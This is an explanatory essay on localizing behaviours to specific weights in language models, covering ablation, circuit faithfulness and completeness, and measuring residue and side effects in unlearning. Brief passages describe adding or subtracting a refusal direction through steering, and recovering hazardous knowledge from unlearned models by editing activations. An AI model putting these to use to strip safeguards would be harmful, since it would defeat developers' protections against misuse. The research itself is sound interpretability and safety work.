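# Localizing a behaviour to all and only the weights responsible for it, and why exact isolation is an ideal

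## What are weights and behaviours, and what is localization for?

In neural network research, localization is the search for the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding, and the multipliers are its weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over and over to fit examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights. The weights give the model behaviours such as naming Paris as the capital of France or answering a polite question with an insult. If researchers could identify the weights responsible for one behaviour, they could inspect, delete or replace them and leave the rest of the model as it was.

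In the strict sense, localization means isolating all the weights responsible for a behaviour and no others. This wording follows Guy Dar's essay *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, which calls the definition idealized.

### A layer small enough to compute by hand

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything added so far. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, which makes them easier to follow.

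The list can run to tens of thousands of numbers in a large model, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the stream at some token holds h = (2, 1), and a feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, which are just tables of weights:

- W₁, with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 2)
- W₂, with rows (2, 1) and (0, −1)

Each of these eight numbers is a weight entry, also called a parameter. The layer computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives the same formula with added constants that the example leaves out.

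The first row of W₁ gives 1×2 + (−1)×1 = 1, and the second gives 0.5×2 + 2×1 = 3. Neither is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. These are the activations of the layer's two neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight lists, one that determines what it responds to (here a row of W₁) and one that determines what it writes (the matching column of W₂). The writing step gives 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 and 0×1 + (−1)×3 = −3. The layer adds (5, −3) to the stream, which now holds (7, −2).

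Weights stay fixed once training is over. Activations are different for every input.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. If the first number in the stream should have been 6, the loss using squared error is (7 − 6)² = 1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The slope for the −1 in W₁ is 4, because a change there is multiplied by 1 (the second number in h), by 2 (the first neuron's weight in W₂), and by 2 again (the slope of the squared error at this point). Training subtracts a small multiple of each slope from its weight. If the multiple is 0.01, the −1 becomes −1.04. After all the weights are updated this way, the first number is 6.31 and the loss falls to about 0.10.

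Even in a layer this small, the correction for this one example changed six of the eight weights. Only the second row of W₂, which is used to compute the other number, stayed the same.

### Switching a weight off

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes, usually by setting weights or activations to zero. Take the −1 in W₁ and make it 0. The first neuron's activation rises from 1 to 2, the layer adds 7 to the first number where it used to add 5, and the stream ends at (9, −2). The same ablation has other effects on other inputs:

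| Input h | First number, intact layer | First number, weight zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| (3, 0) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 5.5 | 7.5 | +2 |

With the input (3, 0), the weight multiplies a zero, so removing it doesn't change the output. Anyone who tested only that input would conclude that the weight does nothing.

The last row shows that the gradient can be zero for a weight whose removal changes the output. This matters because ablating every part of a model separately takes at least one run per part, so researchers often use gradients to rank the candidates first. Zhang and colleagues describe this use of gradients as a lightweight screen before the real intervention. On the input (1, 2), the first neuron's sum is −1, so ReLU sets it to zero, and a slight change in the weight doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, but removing the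 weight raises the sum to 1, which turns the neuron on and changes the output by 2.

If we restore the −1 and zero the 2 in W₁ instead, the stream for the original input ends at (5, 0) rather than (7, −2), so both numbers change. If one behaviour depended on the first number and another on the second, the 2 would be among the weights responsible for both. Superposition, the packing of many features into the same few dimensions, is a reason to expect such sharing throughout a real model.

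A model can depend heavily on a single weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed one weight that earlier researchers had identified in Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on Winogrande, a two-choice test of what a sentence refers to, also fell to chance, and the model lost the ability to predict ordinary text. The ablation shows that the model needs this weight, but gives no reason to think that the weight serves science questions in particular.

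Zero is also not a neutral value. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that zeroing units can push a model's activations outside their normal range, causing damage that has little to do with the units' importance. One partial remedy is to replace a value with its average instead of zero.

### What counts as a behaviour

Dar uses "behaviour" for facts, capabilities, skills, tasks and any other knowledge that a model picks up in training, and gives a toxic tendency as an example of something worth removing. This breadth is useful because the same questions arise whether the target is a date, the ability to add or a habit of insulting people. But an experimenter can't measure "toxicity" without first defining it more precisely. It might mean using slurs in reply to harmless prompts or complying when a user asks for slurs, and a weight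 could matter to one but not the other.

Researchers get around this by fixing a set of inputs and a score. For Barez and colleagues, a behaviour B is a set of prompts, and M is a score for the model's output on each one. The effect of an ablation on B is M for the intact model minus M for the ablated one, averaged over the prompts. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) applies this method to grammar. The test set contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and the score is accuracy at telling the two apart. The experiment silences one unit at a time and records the change in accuracy for each grammatical phenomenon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

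Which weights seem responsible for a behaviour can depend as much on the score as on the inputs. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in another model, OLMo-7B, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 73.3% to 60.5%, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts running text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Their explanation is that a model can still pick the likeliest of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its free text. Judged by accuracy alone, the two weights look moderately useful, even though the model can barely predict text without them. A claim that certain weights are responsible for a behaviour therefore needs to specify both the inputs and the score.

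### Four uses

Dar lists four things that localization would allow: tracing a behaviour, removing it, substituting another for it, and steering the model for a moment.

Tracing means following a behaviour back to part of the model, either to debug it or to learn about it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by intervening directly on the weights of two models with the same architecture, a base model and one specialized for the behaviour. They don't rely on activations because a module can look important there when it only collects or amplifies a signal from earlier in the network, while the capability is in other weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a related complaint that the field has studied activations closely but paid little attention to how the weights compute them.

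Dangerous knowledge is the clearest case for removal. A developer may want a model that is good at biology but useless to someone building a biological weapon. Barez and colleagues describe a technique for this called gradient routing, which controls which weights are updated by training data on a chosen topic. The knowledge then collects in a known region, which engineers can switch off later.

Substitution swaps one behaviour for another, typically one fact for another. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited models' answers to factual questions by targeting the components that look up a fact rather than those that extract the answer afterwards. It then retrained the edited models on half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers to the other half returned. They returned more slowly than under other methods, or not at all. An edit that had only masked the original answers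 would have been easier to undo.

Steering changes the model only during a forward pass, a single run from input to output, and leaves the weights as they are. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example. Researchers average the residual stream over requests that the model refuses, do the same for matched requests that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, v. Adding αv to the stream makes refusal more likely when α is positive and less likely when α is negative, and setting α to zero restores the original model. Steering requires the least localization of the four uses, because it only needs a direction that has the desired effect, even though that direction may well affect other features too. Removal requires something much closer to a full list of the weights involved.

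### Finding a behaviour and understanding it

Researchers who ablate networks often cite the study of brain damage as their precedent, starting with Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who in the 1860s and 1870s linked language loss to injuries in particular brain regions. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) calls this kind of mapping the gold standard for causal claims about brain and behaviour. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zero a random share of the entries in one weight matrix and check the model's text for symptoms of aphasia (language loss after brain damage). They treat the result as a stress test rather than a record of what the matrix normally does.

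In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the processor of an early Atari game console. In a simulation, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but that doesn't make them "Donkey Kong transistors". They carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to depend on and the other two do not. The results were correct but gave almost no idea of how the chip works.

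Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the gap as one between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can show that a component matters to a behaviour and still be equally consistent with several accounts of what the component does. When researchers remove an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), later components also partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect reflects both the head's contribution and the compensation.

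Understanding how a model produces a behaviour doesn't guarantee finding all the weights responsible for it either. Dar distinguishes localization from "mere interpretability" because localization has to identify all the parameters responsible. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers have identified as producing a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it explains. That may be enough to understand how a model does arithmetic, but removing the behaviour would also require finding what accounts for the remaining 20–40%.

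## What does it mean to isolate all and only the weights behind a behaviour?

By Dar's strict standard, localizing a behaviour means isolating "all and only the entries of the weight matrix" that go with it. He treats this as an ideal. In practice, he would allow a small influence on other behaviours and some remnant of the removed one, because models use superposition. The ideal needs to be stated more exactly before anyone can say how far a real model falls short of it, because "all" and "only" can each mean two things. Some combinations of these meanings are easy to satisfy, while others are close to impossible.

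### A formal version

Dar gives no formula, so the following is one interpretation of his sentence. Call the full list of a model's weight entries θ and the chosen set of entries S. Write θ∖S for the same model with every entry in S at zero. Let M be the score for the target behaviour, and let N₁, N₂ and so on be the scores for every other behaviour. Finally, let m be the score of a model that doesn't have the target behaviour at all, such as 25% on a four-choice test. Then S localizes the behaviour if

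- M(θ∖S) = m, so that nothing of the target is left ("all")
- Nₖ(θ∖S) = Nₖ(θ) for every k, so that nothing else has changed ("only")

Nobody can list every other behaviour of a language model, so experimenters can only check the second line on a sample of them. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to this definition, trying to remove small groups of related facts (11 to 40 at a time) from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They assigned a switch, 0 or 1, to each weight under consideration and trained the switches while keeping the weights fixed.

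The training minimized a weighted sum of four penalties. The first penalized any confidence the remaining model had about the target facts, using a uniform guess over the vocabulary as m. The second and third penalized changes in the model's predictions on other facts and on ordinary text, respectively. The fourth penalized the size of the removed set. This last penalty belongs to a different reading of "only" and has no counterpart in the two lines above.

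### Two readings of "all" and two of "only"

"All" could mean every entry that contributes to the behaviour, or just enough entries that zeroing them removes it. The formula tests for the second. Suppose a fact depends on five weights applied in sequence. Zeroing one stops the model from producing the fact but leaves the other four in place, so further training might only have to restore that one. This might be enough for a developer who wants the model to stop reciting a phone number, but a developer who expects someone to retrain the model to recover a dangerous skill would want all five.

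"Only" could mean that no entry in S serves any other behaviour, or that no entry in S is superfluous. An entry can be indispensable to the target behaviour and also serve many others. A weight that the model never uses serves no other behaviour, so zeroing it does no harm, but it is superfluous. In the GPT-2 experiment, the size penalty keeps out superfluous weights, and the penalties on other facts and ordinary text protect other behaviours. Bayazit and colleagues warn that without that protection, the search could select weights that are critical to all coherent language.

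We also need a test for whether a weight contributes to a behaviour. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, count a parameter as relevant to a behaviour if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. They include ablated versions to detect backup parameters, which may have no effect until the parts they stand in for are removed.

The set of entries that pass this test is the only set that contains all and only the relevant entries. Taken literally, Dar's phrase therefore describes something that every behaviour has. Isolating the set is the difficult part, because a developer can remove it cleanly only if the rest of the model works without it.

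If "all" means every weight that contributes to a behaviour, then for almost any behaviour that appears in text, no set of weights S can contain all and only the weights behind it. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to process the words and syntax and produce a token that fits the sentence. The weights that do this contribute to naming Paris, but also to nearly everything else the model does. Including them in S means that S also serves other behaviours, while excluding them leaves out weights that contribute to this one. This conflict arises even before we consider facts or skills.

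Chang and Bergen's experiment suggests how concentrated this common machinery can be. They searched for a small set of weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone, with every other searched weight set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a research model with about a billion weights, they found a set of 1.38 million, or 0.17% of those they searched. When they zeroed this set and kept everything else, the loss rose steeply and the model's text collapsed into repetitions of a single frequent token. Zeroing a random set of the same size, spread over the same matrices, had almost no effect. A full list of the weights that contribute to naming capitals will have to include many from the set they found, and so will a full list for insults.

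The same thing happens with larger units. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for the circuits behind ten language tasks in five models and found every feed-forward layer in every circuit.

Neuroscientists deal with a similar problem by subtraction. To find the brain's language areas, they compare activity while people read sentences with activity while people read lists of made-up words, which cancels out the visual activity common to all reading. Bayazit and colleagues instead exclude the lower half of GPT-2's layers in advance, putting switches only on the upper half. They do this partly because earlier research suggests that the first layers encode basic linguistic features that factual knowledge may depend on.

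Subtracting a background changes the meaning of "all". The set now contains the entries that distinguish the target from the background the experimenter chose, so a different background would give a different set. Subtraction also doesn't guarantee that the remaining sets are separate. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Removing the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

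### Four weights and two behaviours

Two specific behaviours can also share a weight, which adds to the problem of common machinery. A simple model might have four weights, a, b, c and d, each equal to 1. The score for behaviour 1 is a + b, and the score for behaviour 2 is b + c. Neither behaviour uses d. Each behaviour scores 2 in the intact model and would score 0 in a model without it.

To bring behaviour 1 down to 0, S has to contain both a and b, but zeroing b halves behaviour 2's score. If S leaves b out, behaviour 1 keeps at least half of its score, so no set meets both conditions.

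Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, describe how a set falls short. Recall is the share of the behaviour's entries that S contains. Precision is the share of S's entries that belong to the behaviour. "Belong" is ambiguous in the same way as "only", because b belongs to behaviour 1 but not to behaviour 1 alone. The table gives precision under both readings, with behaviour 1 as the target.

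| Set S | Recall | Precision, counting shared entries | Precision, exclusive entries only | Behaviour 1 after zeroing S | Behaviour 2 after zeroing S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

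Adding d to a set changes neither behaviour and can only lower precision. The set {a, b} meets the literal definition, with perfect recall and, if shared entries count, perfect precision, but zeroing it also halves behaviour 2. Zeroing only {a} leaves behaviour 2 intact but removes only half of the target behaviour.

A fifth weight would solve the problem. If behaviour 2 had its own copy of b, zeroing a and b would remove behaviour 1 and nothing else. But every behaviour would then need its own weights, and Dar notes that perfect separation requires the number of parameters to grow linearly with the number of behaviours.

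Nobody knows in advance which weights in a real model serve which behaviour, so researchers have to estimate them. Dar proposes a training method in which each input switches on only some of the neurons. After training, researchers can locate a behaviour by averaging the on/off patterns over examples of it and keeping every neuron whose average passes a threshold. He describes the threshold as a choice between precision and recall, since a lower threshold catches more of the relevant neurons but excludes fewer of the irrelevant ones.

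To see what the threshold can and can't do, suppose that in ten examples of behaviour 1, entry b is on ten times, a nine times, c four times and d once.

| Threshold | Entries kept | Recall | Precision, counting shared entries | Precision, exclusive entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | b | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | a, b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30% | a, b, c | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5% | a, b, c, d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

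A threshold of 50% best identifies the entries that take part in behaviour 1. The exclusive precision doesn't reach 1 at any threshold, and it is worst at the strictest one, because b takes part in behaviour 1 more regularly than any other entry. The averages contain no information about behaviour 2. One could also compute them for behaviour 2 and drop every entry that scores high on both, but that would drop b and leave half of behaviour 1 in the model.

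Setting the coefficients on the four penalties in the GPT-2 experiment involves a similar choice. A larger coefficient on suppressing the target favours recall, and a larger one on preserving everything else favours exclusive precision.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The result for the four weights also depends on how a and b work together. A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if the set can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. There are three simple ways in which behaviour 1 could depend on a and b, and they give different verdicts on a:

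| How a and b combine | Intact | Zero a | Keep only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (a × b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough (the larger of a and b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half ((a + b)/2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements AND, OR and ADDER gates. In the AND case, a is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR case, it is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who zeroes one weight at a time will conclude that neither a nor b matters. The ADDER case is the earlier example on a different scale.

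The AND case is an exception to the claim that sharing makes the ideal unreachable. Setting a to zero reduces behaviour 1 to zero and leaves behaviour 2 at b + c. So {a} satisfies both lines of the formula even though the two behaviours share b. But {a} doesn't contain every entry that contributes to behaviour 1, and restoring a alone would bring the behaviour back. Whether behaviours that share weights can meet the strict definition therefore depends partly on what "all" means.

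Ablation tests necessity, and to test sufficiency, researchers run the candidate set with everything else switched off. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports both tests for circuits that explain a model's answer to one prompt. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model did badly, as expected. On MMLU and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions, it scored about 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as randomly chosen circuits, on a scale where 0 would mean that nothing was left. The floor m should therefore be measured, because assuming that it is zero would have made these circuits look worse than they were.

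Running a set of weights entirely alone is a harsh test, because a set that supplies the names of capitals can hardly show it if the model can no longer produce words. Chang and Bergen suggest adding the set to a small subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand, such as their own next-token predictor, and checking whether the expected behaviour appears in addition to the known one. This also separates the weights that many behaviours share from the set under test, but it only works if the set can do its job with so little support.

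*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for sufficiency. The method looks for the parts of a network's parameters that matter on a given input, and requires any selection that includes those parts to reproduce the output. The parts must therefore work both when everything else is off and when an arbitrary half of everything else is on. This rules out explanations that depend on one convenient way of turning off the rest. Each part is a pattern spread over many weights rather than a single weight.

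### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most studies of circuits use three criteria from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small predicts the name of a recipient in a sentence. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The score F is the average margin by which the model favours the right name over the wrong one. F(M) is the score for the whole model M, and F(C) is the score when only the circuit C is active.

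**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so the circuit alone should do about as well as the model. The model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, which Wang and colleagues express as 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to score similarly when the same weights are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. In the OR gate, the circuit {a} is perfectly faithful because a alone gives the full score. But if we remove a from both, the circuit scores 0, while the model still has b and scores 1. This difference shows that the circuit is missing b.

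**Minimality** requires every member of the circuit to matter in some condition. For each member v, there should be a set K of other members such that removing v after removing K makes a large difference.

Chang and Bergen's version of these criteria applies to single parameters. A set is complete if it contains every relevant parameter, and minimal if it contains only relevant ones. Completeness is Dar's "all", and minimality is his "only" in the literal sense. Chang and Bergen point out that a complete set is always necessary and sufficient, while minimality is independent of both properties. For example, the full model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, but for almost every behaviour it also contains irrelevant parameters.

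All three criteria concern only the target behaviour. In the example with four weights, {a, b} is faithful, complete and minimal for behaviour 1, but removing it halves behaviour 2. A circuit can therefore pass every standard test and still damage other behaviours when deleted. This matters less to circuit researchers, who mostly want to explain a behaviour, but a published circuit does not count as a localization in Dar's sense until someone measures the side effects. The circuit in GPT-2 small is also much coarser than a set of individual weights, since it consists of attention heads with almost 200,000 weight entries each.

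Completeness is hard to establish even for the target alone, because the number of subsets K doubles with each member added to the set. For a set as large as Chang and Bergen's 1.38 million entries, the number of subsets has about 415,000 digits. Wang and colleagues tested only a sample of subsets. Their circuit seemed complete when they used random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire original margin.

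They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. It was slightly more faithful than the fuller circuit, scoring within 0.1 of the model, but random knock-outs easily showed that it was incomplete. Since sampling is unreliable, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* follows other researchers' recommendation of a simpler test, which is to remove the whole circuit and measure how well the model still does the task.

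A circuit can also fail to match the full model by outperforming it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Its final set of 189 attention heads, run alone, did better than the intact model. When the labels in the examples were symbols, the circuit's margin was 0.89 and the model's was 0.55. The usual explanation for such a result, given by Hanna and colleagues, is that the circuit leaves out parts that work against the task.

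Dar's wording leaves open whether a weight that suppresses a behaviour is among those responsible for it. If "responsible" means that changing the weight changes the behaviour, then it is. Hanna and colleagues accordingly rank connections by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts the behaviour. But if the goal is to remove the behaviour, including the suppressors would be counterproductive, because zeroing them could make it stronger.

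### How minimal is minimal?

A large share of the parameters that a search returns can be unnecessary for the behaviour. When Chang and Bergen searched without penalizing larger sets, most of the resulting sets contained roughly half of the model's parameters, because including or excluding most parameters made little difference.

Even with a penalty, "no superfluous entry" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades and illustrate them with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

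- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise
- v₆ always outputs 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the result is always x₂. A circuit works if it also outputs x₂ on every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
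| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

In the locally minimal example, removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, so testing one part at a time makes both look essential. But if both are removed, the remaining part, v₁, works on its own. Most researchers only have enough compute to test parts one at a time, and even that can take a lot of checks. To guarantee a locally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues need a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts. If the parts were a billion weight entries, that would be on the order of a billion billion checks.

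The circuits {v₂, v₄} and {v₁} both work, neither has an unnecessary part, and they share no parts. So if "all" means enough entries and "only" means no superfluous ones, there may be several correct answers to which weights are responsible. Defining responsibility by removal has the same problem. For the fact that depends on five weights in a row, removing any one of the five stops the model from producing the fact, so each is a minimal set on its own. Only the reading that requires every contributing entry guarantees a single answer, but it also includes the weights for grammar.

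### Representational, causal and editable localization

Researchers use three different kinds of evidence to claim that a behaviour is localized, and much of the disagreement about whether knowledge in language models is localized comes from confusing them.

Representational localization means that a small set of units is enough to read off some information. For example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of ten neurons might detect whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in a specific way. Editable localization means that changing a small region of the model's weights changes the behaviour while keeping changes to other behaviour within some limit.

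One kind of success doesn't establish the others. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, and an edit can work even in a part of the model that had little to do with the original behaviour.

Dar's strict definition requires causal localization to individual weight entries. An ordinary causal claim is that some set of units matters to a behaviour. Dar's definition also requires that no other entries matter to the behaviour and that these entries matter to nothing else, two conditions that causal claims rarely include. It doesn't require representational localization, because a set of weights could satisfy the formula even if no classifier could read anything useful from the neurons it feeds.

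Editable localization follows only partly from the formula. Zeroing weights is an edit, so if a set satisfies both lines, zeroing it deletes the behaviour without changing the other scores. But the formula doesn't guarantee that one can replace the behaviour with another without side effects. Suppose a third behaviour in the four-weight model depends on a, but only when a is greater than 5. If a is 1, setting it to 0 doesn't affect this behaviour, so a is harmless to it by the formula's test. But if installing a new fact means raising a to 6, the third behaviour changes too. Dar wants localization to allow replacement as well as removal, which would require the other scores to stay the same for every value an editor might write into S.

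## How much may be left behind, and how much else may change?

Dar's ideal becomes a standard that a real model can pass or fail once it includes two tolerances, one for residue and one for side effects. The scores from the formal version are enough to define both. Residue is the part of the target's score that survives the removal, measured from the floor m, the score of a model without the behaviour:

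residue = (M(θ∖S) − m) / (M(θ) − m)

The side effect on another behaviour is the share of its score that changes:

side effect = |Nₖ(θ∖S) − Nₖ(θ)| / Nₖ(θ)

Suppose a model's accuracy on questions about some topic is 90% before the removal and 12% after it, and guessing would give 10%. Its accuracy has fallen from 80 points above chance to 2 points above, so the residue is 2/80, or 2.5%. If its accuracy on another task falls from 80% to 79%, the side effect there is 1/80, or 1.25%. With tolerances of 5% for residue and 1% for side effects, this removal would pass on residue but fail on side effects.

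Both percentages are less reliable than they look. The second formula measures from zero rather than from chance. If the other task is a four-choice test, the model has lost 1 of the 55 points it had above chance, so the side effect is 1.8%. A residue of 2.5% is hard to distinguish from none, because on a test of 100 questions, a model that only guesses will get 12 or more right about 30% of the time.

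A score far below the floor isn't a success either. If a model picks an option for every question on a long test and gets only 1% right, when guessing would get 10%, it must still have some information about the right answers, or it couldn't avoid them so reliably.

### Why one pair of numbers misleads

Almost every removal method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of weights to zero or the length of retraining. A stronger setting usually leaves less of the behaviour behind but does more damage to the model's other abilities, so one measurement of each describes the method at only one setting.

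In the four-weight model from the previous section, behaviour 1 scores a + b, behaviour 2 scores b + c, and every weight starts at 1. Suppose two methods shrink weights gradually instead of zeroing them in one step. Method X reduces a to zero before changing b, while method Y shrinks a and b together.

| Residue of behaviour 1 | Side effect on behaviour 2, method X | Side effect on behaviour 2, method Y |
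|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

X and Y perform equally at full removal but differ at partial removal. X can remove half of behaviour 1 without damaging behaviour 2, while Y starts to damage behaviour 2 immediately. Separability is how far a behaviour can be reduced before other behaviours get worse. In this model it is one half, which can be found only by comparing several rows of the table.

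Some researchers merge the two quantities into one score, which loses even more information. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a removal method of the same name, ranks methods by a harmonic mean, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply. In one comparison, BLADE scored 0.970 and gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, scored 0.587. Gradient ascent had preserved the retained material just as well, and its score was low only because it left target knowledge behind. A reader who saw only 0.587 couldn't tell whether the knowledge had survived or the model had broken.

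### What an average hides

An average side effect of 1.25% over twenty tasks could mean that performance fell by 1.25% on every task, or that it fell by 25% on one and not at all on the other nineteen. If someone has removed a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that one task may well be vaccine design, which draws on much of the same biology, while arithmetic and French grammar are unaffected.

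The formal version avoids this by requiring the condition to hold for every other behaviour separately, and a tolerance should work the same way. In practice, this means choosing tests that range from closely to distantly related to the target, and reporting each result separately. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, includes such tests. It has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Experimenters train a model on all of them, make it forget some of the authors, and then test it on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

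TOFU then combines three scores for each of these groups into a harmonic mean called Model Utility, which reflects a collapse in one score better than an ordinary average does. If eight of the nine scores are 0.8 and one has fallen to 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72, which suggests only mild damage, while the harmonic mean is 0.45. But neither mean covers behaviours that nobody tested. The retained facts closest to the forgotten ones are also easy to preserve in TOFU, because one invented author's biography doesn't depend on another's in the way that vaccine design depends on virology.

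### What should the model be like afterwards?

The residue formula needs a floor, and there are at least three candidates. The simplest is chance, such as the uniform guess over the vocabulary in the GPT-2 experiment.

But a model that lacks only one fact doesn't guess uniformly. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the neurons that a model uses to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Such a model would beat chance on a multiple-choice test whose wrong options included writers from other regions, because it could rule them out. Reducing its score to chance would mean removing that related knowledge as well as the fact.

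A refusal is another possible floor. For a developer who only cares about what users see, "I can't help with that" may be as good as ignorance. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who can edit the activations may be able to subtract the direction that produces the refusal. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for such a direction in models trained with six methods to forget hazardous biology. It found a clean direction in only one model, so refusal can't be the general explanation for knowledge that survives this kind of training.

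The third candidate is a model trained from scratch without the data in question. Researchers in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data, usually aim for this standard. TOFU uses invented authors partly to make such a comparison practical. Because no other text mentions them, experimenters only have to repeat a short final stage of training, leaving out the authors to be forgotten.

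The choice of reference can change how an edit is judged. The edited model in the earlier example scores 12% on the target and 79% on the other task. A retrained model might score 18% on the target, because it can infer some answers from the remaining data, and 78% on the other task, because the omitted data had helped with that too. Compared with the retrained model, the edited one would be 6 points too low on the target, and its side effect of 1.25% would be smaller than the change caused by omitting the data. Scoring too low can harm privacy, because an outsider who finds a model unusually bad at one person's details can guess that someone deleted them.

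Still, a retrained model is the wrong reference for some purposes. Leaving certain documents out of training doesn't necessarily remove a behaviour. A model that never saw a paper on weaponizing a virus might piece the method together from ordinary textbooks, and it would then match the reference perfectly while still being dangerous. A toxic tendency may not come from any definable set of documents. The retrained model is a suitable reference when a person asks to have their data deleted. For a hazardous skill, a better reference is performance at chance, or at some level the developer considers safe.

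### Changing the training set in retrospect

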